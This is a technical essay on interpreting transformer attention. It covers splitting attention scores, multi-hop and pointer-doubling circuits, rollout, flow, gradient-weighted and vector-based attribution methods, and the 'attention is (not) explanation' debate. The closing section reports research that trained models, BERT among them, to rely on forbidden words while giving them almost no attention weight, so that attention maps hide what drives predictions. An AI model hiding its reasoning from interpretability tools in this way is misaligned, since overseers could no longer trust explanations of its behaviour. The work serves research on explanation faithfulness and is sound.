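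According to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), Akyürek and colleagues found induction heads that copy a token only after matching a run of two or more tokens before it. Such a head depends on several earlier links, none of which needs to appear in the final token's row.

### Splitting the score

A head's scores are linear in the query, which makes it possible to calculate how much of a score comes from an earlier layer. Let r be the query token's vector just before layer 3 reads the memory, and let o be what layer 3 retrieves and adds to it. Leaving aside normalisation and the MLP for now, the vector that enters layer 4 is r + o. If xⱼ is memory token j, and M combines layer 4's query and key matrices and the division by √d, the score of that memory is

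sⱼ = (r + o) M xⱼᵀ = r M xⱼᵀ + o M xⱼᵀ

The r term is the score the memory would have received without layer 3's look-up, and the o term is what the look-up added. For premise 3 to hold, the o term must be larger for R7 than for the other rooms.

The numbers below are invented, with one memory token per room. They describe two models that produce the same attention map in layer 4.

| Room | Model A: from r | Model A: from o | Model B: from r | Model B: from o | Total score, both | Weight, both |
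|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.886 |
| Each of the other seven | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |

In model A, removing the o term leaves every room with a score of 1, and R7's weight falls from 0.886 to 0.125, so layer 3's output determined where layer 4 attended. In model B, removing the o term lowers every score by the same amount, which has no effect on a softmax, so R7 keeps its weight of 0.886. Model B might already have retrieved R2's location in layer 1.

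Intermediate cases are also possible. If r and o each added 4 to R7's score and nothing to the others, R7's weight would be 0.998 with both terms and 0.886 without o. The look-up in layer 3 would make the next one slightly sharper but would not determine its target. Whether one step "depends on" another is then a matter of degree, and a researcher should report how much the weight changes.

The o term can be divided further. Since o is a sum of contributions wᵢ f(xᵢ), one for each memory, the part of R7's score that comes from R2 is

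Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ) M xⱼᵀ, summed over the frames i from R2

where xⱼ is a frame from R7. This separates R2's influence from that of other rooms that received some weight in layer 3. A large value would link the two bright cells of the published map directly.

#### Normalisation and the MLP

In the real model, SAT normalises the query's vector before each block, so the scale of the r term depends partly on o, which complicates the split. The usual remedy is to record the scaling factor during the episode and hold it fixed, so that the terms add up again.

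The MLP at the end of layer 3 is a bigger problem, because its output depends on r and o together and doesn't divide into a part for each. One solution is to run the MLP on r + o and then on r alone, and count the difference as part of layer 3's influence. Including this difference matters if the MLP turns R2's location into R7's. Layer 4 also has a self-attention block before it reads the memory, but with a single query vector this block only multiplies the vector by fixed matrices, so the two parts stay separate.

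Large models have many more terms. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) traces the scores of late heads in a language model back to every earlier head, in a case where previous research had established which earlier heads affect them. With the full vectors, many earlier heads appeared to contribute and the known links did not stand out. They did when the calculation kept only the few directions that carried most of the signal. In SAT, only three look-ups come before layer 4, so noise may be less of a problem, but a large o term could still combine several effects that partly cancel.

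Another approach examines the model's matrices without running any episode. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) takes a set of directions in the residual stream that carry a particular piece of information and measures how strongly each head's query matrix responds to them. Applied to SAT, this would show whether layer 4 can use place codes in its query, but not whether layer 3 had supplied one in a given episode. It therefore complements the split of the score but can't replace it.

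### Could the attention matrices find the opposite room?

The o term can favour R7 without help from the MLP only if layer 4's own matrices can convert R2's code into R7's.

The angle formulas for the sinusoidal codes showed that they can, since one fixed matrix turns the code of cell i into that of cell 10 − i. If layer 4 applies this matrix to the code it received and compares the result with the code of cell j, each frequency ω contributes

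sin(ω(10 − i)) sin(ωj) + cos(ω(10 − i)) cos(ωj) = cos(ω(10 − i − j))

Each of these cosines equals 1, its maximum, when j = 10 − i, so the opposite room gets the highest score whichever room the dancer was in.

The table gives the result for a dancer in R2 (cell 2) when the code has a single frequency of 30 degrees per cell. The weights are for matrices that multiply each match by 20, with one memory token per room.

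| Room | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Match | −0.87 | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

The neighbouring cells 7 and 9 get some weight because their codes are similar to that of cell 8. Higher frequencies would separate the codes more clearly.

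The regular numbering makes the conversion simple, but it isn't essential. The usual sinusoidal codes of eight different rooms are linearly independent, so a single matrix can map each code to any chosen target. The attention matrices could therefore learn even arbitrary pairings of rooms, as long as the pairings stayed the same across episodes.

All of this is derived from the form of the codes, and the trained model may work differently. One test is to multiply, for each pair of rooms, the place code of one by layer 3's value and output matrices, then by layer 4's M, and then by the place code of the other. The resulting eight-by-eight table would show how strongly a location retrieved in layer 3 directs layer 4 towards each room. If the highest number in every row belonged to the opposite room, the matrices would contain the step that premise 3 requires. If the table showed no such pattern,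 the MLP might still do the conversion, so the result would not refute the premise.

### Longer chains

The opposite-room question needs two hops. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) extends the induction task to k hops to study longer chains.

For a sequence of tokens X₁, X₂, and so on, Sanford and colleagues define find¹(i) as the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the token Xᵢ. Formally, it is the latest position j, no later than i, for which Xⱼ₋₁ = Xᵢ. Repeating the step from there gives find²(i), and the task is to output the token at findᵏ(i), the position reached after k steps. If a token along the way has no earlier occurrence, the output is a blank. With k = 1, this is the ordinary induction task.

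Consider a sequence of ten letters:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | f | a |

The pairs can be read as directions between rooms: d leads to e, c to d, b to c, and a to b. The f is filler. The final a is the query, and the task is to find the room four steps from a. The chain runs from position 10 through positions 8, 6 and 4 to position 2, which holds the answer, e.

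#### One hop per layer

In one method, only the query token searches. In layer 1, every token copies the letter before it, as in an induction head. In each later layer, the query token makes one hop, using the letter and position it has just found to select the next memory.

| Layer | Query token attends to | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 9 | the letter before it, f (not needed) |
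| 2 | position 8 | b, one hop away |
| 3 | position 6 | c, two hops away |
| 4 | position 4 | d, three hops away |
| 5 | position 2 | e, four hops away |

After layer 1, each look-up depends on the previous one through query-composition. In the attention map, the query's row shows all four hops in order. The method takes k + 1 layers for k hops, so five layers for four hops and 17 for 16.

#### Pointer doubling

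The other method uses all tokens at once. In layer 2, every token finds the position one hop away and stores it as a pointer. In layer 3, every token attends to the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there, which gives it a pointer two hops long. In layer 4, it follows that pointer and copies another two-hop pointer, along with the letter at the end of the copied pointer. The distance doubles with each layer, so this method is called pointer doubling.

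This table shows where four of the tokens attend. A dash means that the chain has run out.

| Layer | Token 4 | Token 6 | Token 8 | Query token (10) | Hops the query token has covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | – | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The query token obtains the answer, e, without attending to position 2, where the e is, or to position 4. By layer 4, token 6 contains the result of the last two hops, and the query copies it from there. Someone who reads only the query's row would see positions 8, 8 and 6 after the first layer, and might conclude that the model made two hops and stopped halfway.

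The repeated visit to position 8 also differs from one in SAT, where the memory would be unchanged. In layer 3, token 8 contains a pointer that it did not contain at the start of layer 2, so the query retrieves new information from it.

Sanford and colleagues prove that pointer doubling solves the task for k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and one head per layer, where the brackets mean rounding down. Four layers are enough for four hops, and six are enough for 16. They also give a conditional proof about whether fewer layers could be enough, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also cite in *Fast attention mechanisms*.

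### What trained models did

Models can learn something close to pointer doubling from examples alone. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on 100-token sequences with questions of up to 16 hops. The four-layer model did well up to four hops, the five-layer model up to eight, and the six-layer model up to 16.

To find out how, they compared each head's full attention map with an ideal map in which every token puts all its weight on the position a given number of hops away. In the four-layer model on four-hop questions, heads in layers 2 and 3 closely matched the one-hop map and heads in layer 4 matched the two-hop map, as in the pointer-doubling table. In the six-layer model on a 16-hop question, the heads they plotted from layers 2 to 6 followed pointers of one, one, two, three and eight hops, whereas exact doubling would have had four instead of three.

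Another six-layer model, which Sanford and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples, learned to make one hop at a time. On three-hop questions, it had one-hop heads in layers 4, 5 and 6. A four-layer model trained on the same number of examples had such heads in only two layers, and it did fairly well on two-hop questions but poorly on three-hop ones. So neither the task nor the number of layers determines the method.

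A head's role can change with the question, even within one model. In the six-layer model that had learned pointer doubling, one head in the last layer followed pointers of one, three, five or seven hops, depending on how many hops the question asked for. An attention map for one question would therefore not reliably show what that head does on another.

This evidence is better than the map from the opposite-room experiment because it covers every token's row and several inputs. It also includes a failure for comparison, in which the four-layer model got 61% of tokens wrong on 16-hop questions and its later heads did not clearly match any of the ideal maps. But the comparison uses attention weights alone. Sanford and colleagues did not split the scores to check that each look-up used the pointer from the previous layer, and they describe their single-input example as suggestive, "while not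 conclusive".

SAT cannot use pointer doubling because its memory is fixed. It can make at most one hop per layer, so its four layers allow at most four hops, and the query's row would show each of them.

The three-layer agent that Fang and Rajan trained has no such restriction, since its memory tokens exchange information. In principle, a token could join its transition to the next one in layer 1, then combine two of these two-move paths into a four-move path in layer 2, if the agent recorded the transitions in an order the mask allows. The query could then retrieve the endpoint of the four moves by attending to a single memory token in layer 3.

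## Combining attention maps from several layers

When memory tokens exchange information, as in Fang and Rajan's agent, a later layer's map does not show where a token's content came from. Several methods combine the attention maps of all layers to trace the information the query received to the original inputs. They differ in how they measure the link between two tokens and in how they join links into paths.

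### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which treats each attention weight as the proportion of one token's information that comes from another. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it, and an input's share is the sum over all paths that lead from it to the query. The calculation has three steps:

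1. Average the attention maps of all heads in a layer into one matrix A, with one row for each token that collects information.
2. Replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term represents the residual stream, which carries each token's old vector forward.
3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left. The query's row of the product contains its shares of the original inputs.

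Take a two-layer model with two memory tokens, a and b, and a query token q.

| Row | Weights on a, b and q | Row of 0.5A + 0.5I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, a | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Layer 1, b | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| Layer 1, q | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) |
| Layer 2, q | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.4, 0.55) |

The share of a in the query's final vector is

0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.2375

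The middle term, 0.16, is the part that arrives through b. The same calculation gives b a share of 0.2675 and q a share of 0.495. On the layer 2 map alone, a has a weight of only 0.1, so rollout recovers an indirect path that this map does not show.

Suppose that the value vector a sends to b in layer 1 is zero. Then nothing from a can reach the query through b. Rollout still assigns 0.2375 to a, including 0.16 for the path through b, because it does not use value vectors. This problem is realistic because attention sinks combine large weights with value vectors close to zero.

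Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* by extending norm-based analysis to the residual stream and normalisation. They compared the length of the vector a token receives from other tokens with the length of the vector it keeps from itself. Other tokens supplied an average of 18.8% of the total in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, a related language model, whereas rollout's formula implies 48.6% and 47.9%. The measured figure ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% within BERT-base, so no single constant would fit every token and layer.

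With 0.2A + 0.8I in the three-token example, a's share falls from 0.2375 to 0.062. The contribution of the path through b falls from 0.16 to 0.026, proportionally more than that of the direct link, because this path uses attention twice. The apparent importance of a two-step path therefore depends heavily on a constant that nobody measured in the model.

Rollout represents residual connections with the identity matrix, but its flaw is that it gives them the same weight everywhere. Two reviews from 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and the one by Mondal and Jagtap, describe rollout as ignoring these connections, which is slightly unfair.

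A causal mask, which lets tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, also distorts rollout because it gives the earliest tokens the most paths to the query. For example, if three tokens spread their attention evenly over everything the mask allows, two layers of rollout from the last token assign 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 to the first, second and third tokens. The first token scores higher than the second even though both layers spread attention evenly. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without such a mask and recommend correcting for this bias in models that have one, so Fang and Rajan's agent would need the correction.

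### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, starts from the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. For each input, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the most the network could carry between that input and the query. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity.

In the three-token example, the direct link carries 0.05 from a, the path through b carries 0.4, and the path through q's own earlier vector carries 0.05, for a total of 0.5. The totals for b and q are 0.45 and 0.55. The three totals add up to more than 1 because the algorithm calculates each input's flow separately, using the full capacity of the network each time. Flow ranks a above b, while rollout reverses that order using the same weights. Setting the value vector from a to b to zero changes neither result.

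Flow is also slow. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the running time of rollout grows with the square of the number of tokens, and that of flow grows with the fourth power, so doubling the number of tokens could multiply the running time of flow by 16.

The ten-letter pointer-doubling example is a harder test for both methods, because the query never attends to position 2, which holds the answer, e. If every token puts all its weight where pointer doubling requires, rollout gives position 2 a share of 0.0625. It gives the same share to position 1, which holds an irrelevant letter, and 0.125 to each of positions 3 to 8. Attention flow gives all ten positions the same value, 0.5. Both methods show that the e could have reached the query, but neither identifies it as the answer.

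### Gradient-weighted attention

Rollout and flow produce the same map whichever answer a researcher wants to explain. For an image that contains two objects, for example, rollout highlights the same regions for either object. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout also does not separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

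Their remedy weights each link by its effect on the score of the chosen answer. The first version also passes relevance scores backwards through every part of the network. The simpler version in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) needs only attention weights and gradients. If y is the score of the answer, it replaces each attention map with

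Ā = average over heads of max(0, A × ∂y/∂A)

where the multiplication is entry by entry. The relevance matrix R starts as the identity, and each self-attention layer updates it to R + ĀR.

The gradient brings in the value vectors that rollout leaves out. By the chain rule, the derivative of y with respect to the weight wⱼ is g · f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) is the transformed value of memory j and g is the gradient of y with respect to the head's output. Multiplying by the weight gives

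wⱼ × ∂y/∂wⱼ = g · (wⱼ f(xⱼ))

This is the memory's contribution, measured along the direction that affects the answer. For memories A, B and C in the earlier example, where the answer depended only on the first number, the results are 0.042, 0.3 and 0, which match their actual effects. If the value vector a sends to b is zero, the link between them scores zero and the path through b disappears.

The method discards negative values before averaging the heads. A memory that lowers the score of the chosen answer therefore looks the same as one with no effect. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes, so they can be misleading about what would happen if a memory were absent.

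The size of the residual term still has to be chosen. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (2023) replaces the fixed balance with one calculated from gradients and activations.

### Better measures of each link

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) use value zeroing to measure how much one token relies on another. They run a layer normally, then again with the second token's value vector set to zero in every head. They leave the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. The score is the cosine distance between the first token's two outputs. Because these are outputs of the whole layer, the score also captures what the MLP does with the information.

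This would give the empty link from a to b a score of zero. But removing one token at a time can underestimate information that many tokens share. In SAT, all 32 frames of a performance carry the same place code, so removing one frame would hardly change the total. A researcher would need to zero all the frames from that room at once.

ALTI, or Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, scores links without removing anything. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, split the output y of an attention block into one vector tⱼ per token, plus a constant. A token's share depends on how close its vector is to the output:

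cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − tⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − tₖ‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A token gets no share if its vector is at least as far from y as the zero vector is.

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). The last two cancel, so the output is (3, 0). Norm-based analysis ranks those two first because they are longer, while ALTI attributes all of the contribution to the first token.

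Both methods still combine layers with rollout's matrix multiplication, which can give a misleading result even when the score of every link is accurate. For example, b's vector after layer 1 might be (3, 3), with the first number from b itself and the second from a. In layer 2, the query q copies only the first number from b. The links from a to b and from b to q are both strong, so their product is large, even though nothing from a reaches q.

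### Keeping the vectors apart

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by carrying vectors through the layers instead of reducing each link to a number. It splits each token's vector into parts, one for each original input, and passes each part through the next layer separately. In the example above, the part of b's vector that comes from a is (0, 3). Layer 2 copies only the first number, so the part of the query's new vector that comes from a is zero.

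DecompX keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the actual run, which makes those steps linear. The MLP needs an approximation, so for each entry DecompX divides the activation function's output by its input and multiplies every part by that ratio. The parts then still add up to the correct output. Finally, it passes the parts through the layer that produces the answer, which gives each input a positive or negative score for every possible answer.

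The approximation can miss cases where one input suppresses another. If token a contributes 3 and token b contributes −4, their sum is −1, and an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero outputs 0. The ratio is then 0, so both tokens score zero, even though the 3 from a would have passed through without b.

Ferrando and Voita introduced information flow routes in 2024. The method returns a small graph of paths instead of one score per input. It works backwards from the prediction, and at each token it keeps only the links whose contribution exceeds a threshold and follows them to the layer below. It measures contributions in a similar way to ALTI. For example, if the weights in the rollout table were the contributions, a threshold of 0.15 would keep the path from a through b to q and drop the two weaker routes from a.

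This kind of graph comes closer to supporting a claim about multi-hop retrieval because it keeps the intermediate tokens. But the threshold can hide attention that is spread across many frames. If 32 frames from R2 each received a weight of 0.03, a threshold of 0.05 would remove them all, even though together they received nearly all the attention.

### How well the methods perform

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with importance scores from input gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, respectively.

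This advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model, DistilBERT, which is a compact version of BERT. On 100 examples of judging the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Mohebbi and colleagues also compared several methods with word removal, using BERT and sentences that test grammatical agreement. They applied rollout to each method's scores.

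| Scores combined by rollout | Correlation before fine-tuning | Correlation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Rollout of attention weights did no better than random numbers here, although Abnar and Zuidema obtained 0.71 on a similar problem. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and sentences differ, but success on a small model is weak evidence that a method will work on a larger one. Even value zeroing, the best method in this comparison, agreed only loosely with the effect of removing words.

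Deletion tests remove the words that a method ranks highest and measure how much the probability of the model's prediction falls. A larger drop suggests the method found words the model relied on. Ferrando and colleagues averaged the drop across tests that deleted different shares of the words, up to half. They report BERT results for GlobEnc, which applies rollout to norm-based contributions, and for integrated gradients, which does not use attention weights.

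| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Most of ALTI's advantage comes from how it scores links. When Ferrando and colleagues kept the multiplication but scored links by each vector's distance from the output instead of its length, the drop on short reviews rose from 0.134 to 0.300. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently outperformed earlier vector-based and gradient-based methods on faithfulness tests.

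Chefer and colleagues covered pixels in order of relevance and measured how quickly an image classifier lost accuracy. On their summary score, where lower is better, the last layer's raw attention scored 24.0, rollout 20.1 and their own method 17.0. Their method scored 18.0 when applied to the last layer alone, so combining layers helped only slightly in this model once gradients had weighted the attention links.

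Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) combine layers without multiplying them in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. They average gradient-weighted attention over all heads and layers, then use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, to turn the average into a score for each token. They conclude that attention weights can usefully contribute to established explanation methods. In the simplest of their three versions, however, the value of a group of tokens is the sum of its members' scores, so each token's Shapley value equals its own score and the Shapley step leaves the average unchanged. The 2026 reviews offer little new evidence on rollout itself, since both base their case against it on 2020 work by Chefer and colleagues.

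All these tests check only which inputs mattered. A method could rank every word correctly and still be wrong about which layers and intermediate tokens carried the information, and a claim about hops depends on those. Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the deleted word.

### What combining maps adds when the memory is fixed

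Because SAT's memory is fixed, rollout has no indirect paths to find. If wⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is the weight on memory j in layer l, rollout gives that memory a share of

wⱼ⁽⁴⁾/2 + wⱼ⁽³⁾/4 + wⱼ⁽²⁾/8 + wⱼ⁽¹⁾/16

The remaining 1/16 belongs to the original query. Rollout is therefore a weighted average of the query's four attention rows, with the same weights for every question and every trained model.

The average also loses the order of the look-ups. It gives layer 3 a weight of 0.25 and layer 4 a weight of 0.5. If we ignore the first two layers, a query that attends only to R2 in layer 3 and only to R7 in layer 4 gives R2 a share of 0.25 and R7 a share of 0.5. A query that attends only to R7 in layer 3 and equally to R2 and R7 in layer 4 produces the same shares. A reader could distinguish these cases from the four separate rows.

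Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method has a rule for models like SAT, in which a decoder repeatedly attends to an unchanging set of tokens. In the object detector they study, image tokens exchange information before the decoder attends to them, so the rule must also trace that exchange. SAT has no such stage, so apart from some scaling, the rule reduces to adding up the query's gradient-weighted attention rows across layers. Each layer's importance therefore depends on its effect on the answer, not on a fixed fraction.

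Premise 3 raises a further problem because it concerns how R2 affects where the query attends next. The dance comes from R7's frames, and R2's place code may only direct the query to them. DecompX treats the attention weights as given, so it could give R7 all the credit for the dance even if the model could not have found R7 without R2. Rollout can instead credit R2 even when the model did not use it to find R7. If models A and B from the previous section also had the same maps in earlier layers, rollout would give R2 the same share in both, although only model A uses what layer 3 retrieved to find R7.

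Gradient-weighted attention can distinguish the two models because its gradients also pass through layer 4's query. In model B, where layer 3 has no effect on where layer 4 attends, R2 gets no credit for directing it. In model A, R2 gets some credit, but too little. Extrapolating from the gradient predicts that removing layer 3's output would lower R7's weight by 0.40, but the weight actually falls by 0.76. If layer 3 added 8 to R7's score instead of 4, the predicted fall would be only 0.02 and the actual fall 0.87. Once R7's weight is close to 1, a small change in its score hardly affects it, so the gradient can shrink even as the first look-up's effect grows.

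## Whether attention weights explain a model's answer

Attention maps, however carefully combined, explain a model's answer only if the weights reflect how the model reached it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they often don't. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments had not shown this. The dispute, which continues, bears on premise 4 of the opposite-room argument, that the model's answer depends on the two look-ups in the map.

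### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention counts as explanation depends on which of these properties a researcher wants.

The opposite-room map is very plausible, because a person would also recall where the dancer was and then think of the room opposite. But training rewarded SAT only for naming the right dance, so the resemblance to human reasoning is no evidence that the map is faithful. Faithfulness doesn't depend on correct answers either, because an accurate account of how a model reached a wrong answer is still faithful (Serrano and Smith, 2019, *Is Attention Interpretable?*).

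### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace's argument has three premises:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each input matters.
2. If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. In trained models, both expectations often fail.

They mainly tested recurrent models with a single attention layer. The recurrent network reads a text word by word, in both directions, and produces a vector for each word that can contain information from every other word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For comparison, they trained models with a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

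#### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with how much the prediction changed when they left out each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, if there are no ties.

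| Task | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, simple encoder | Leaving words out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Posts about baseball (against hockey) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Patients with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions that need two linked facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The last row is the closest to multi-hop retrieval, but the recurrent model answered only 48% of those questions correctly, and models with simple encoders did much worse on question answering in general. The weak agreement in that row may be partly because the model had not learned the task.

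Gradients and leaving words out, the two measures compared with attention, are also imperfect. Jain and Wallace don't treat them as ground truth, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. However, the two measures generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention, which noise alone would not explain. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing.

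#### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The typical change in the prediction was often small, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. For many texts, the distance between the two sets of weights was close to the maximum possible on the measure used.

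Patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights did change the model's predictions for them, probably because a few words in their records are strong evidence of the disease and the model has to attend to them.

#### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith set a much lower standard. They asked only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention layer itself, regardless of which words the information in those vectors came from. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a randomly chosen weight.

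Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect. In Serrano and Smith's main recurrent models, only this removal changed the predicted class in 8% to 12% of cases, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed it. They suggest this is because several sentences in a document often carry the same evidence, so the model can do without any one of them.

They also removed weights one after another until the prediction changed. If attention ranked the vectors well by importance, removing the highest weights first should change the prediction after few removals. In every model whose encoder mixed information across words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. When the encoder processed each word separately, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

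### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter reject the second premise. They argue that even if a model could combine the same evidence in several ways and reach the same prediction, it still used one of them. They treat attention as one possible explanation, so an alternative set of weights doesn't make the original false. They accept that alternatives matter to someone who wants the one faithful account of how a model links inputs to outputs.

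They also object to how Jain and Wallace found the alternatives. The search adjusted each text's weights separately and independently of the parameters that normally compute them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep a single number constant. It did not show that any trained model would produce such weights.

#### Does the task need attention?

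Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test replaced the learned weights with uniform ones and retrained the model. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 for baseball and hockey posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention doesn't explain a model's answers on tasks where the model doesn't need it.

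The baseball and hockey posts also showed the weakest agreement between attention weights and gradients in Jain and Wallace's tests. Some of their evidence against attention as an explanation therefore comes from a task in which the weights contributed little.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of a model from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary between ordinary models. The weights were surprisingly stable for short film reviews. For patients without diabetes, they varied widely even though nobody had tried to change them, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for this group less striking.

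#### Trained adversaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. Each of these adversaries had to use the same ordinary parameters to produce its weights for every text. They partly succeeded. On long film reviews, one adversary scored 0.906, about the same as the original, and its weights differed from the original's by an average distance of 0.405 (the maximum is about 0.69). Attention was easy to manipulate, though less easy than the separate searches had suggested.

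In a diagnostic test, a simple network that processes each word separately was given the attention weights from each model and trained to make the predictions. If the weights identify useful words, the network should do well.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
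| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights guided the network better than the weights it learned itself, which is good evidence that they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse guides in three of the four tasks. For diabetes, this may be partly because the adversary was a poorer model, scoring only 0.690 on the task. For film reviews, the adversaries were nearly as accurate as the original models.

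Still, the diagnostic measures whether the weights are useful to another model, not whether they are faithful. An adversary might attend to "was" because its encoder had moved information from "waste" into that word's vector. Its weights would then correctly show which vector it used, but they would be useless to a network that receives "was" without its context.

### Models trained to hide their attention

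Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to rely on certain words while giving them almost no weight. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when forbidden words receive no weight and grows without limit as their total weight approaches 1. The number λ sets the penalty's strength.

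One of their models was BERT, which has 12 layers. They blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer, so only the token that makes the prediction could combine the two groups. The table shows results with the penalty applied to that token's average attention weight across heads, with λ = 0.1.

| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary weight on forbidden words | Accuracy with penalty | Weight with penalty |
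|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 0.01% |
| Gender from pronouns | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, with an irrelevant sentence added | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.9% | under 0.01% |

In the sentiment task, the forbidden words were the entire film review. Without them, the model could only guess, so an accuracy of 90.9% means it was still using them. Penalising the head with the most weight on forbidden words, instead of the average across heads, gave similar results.

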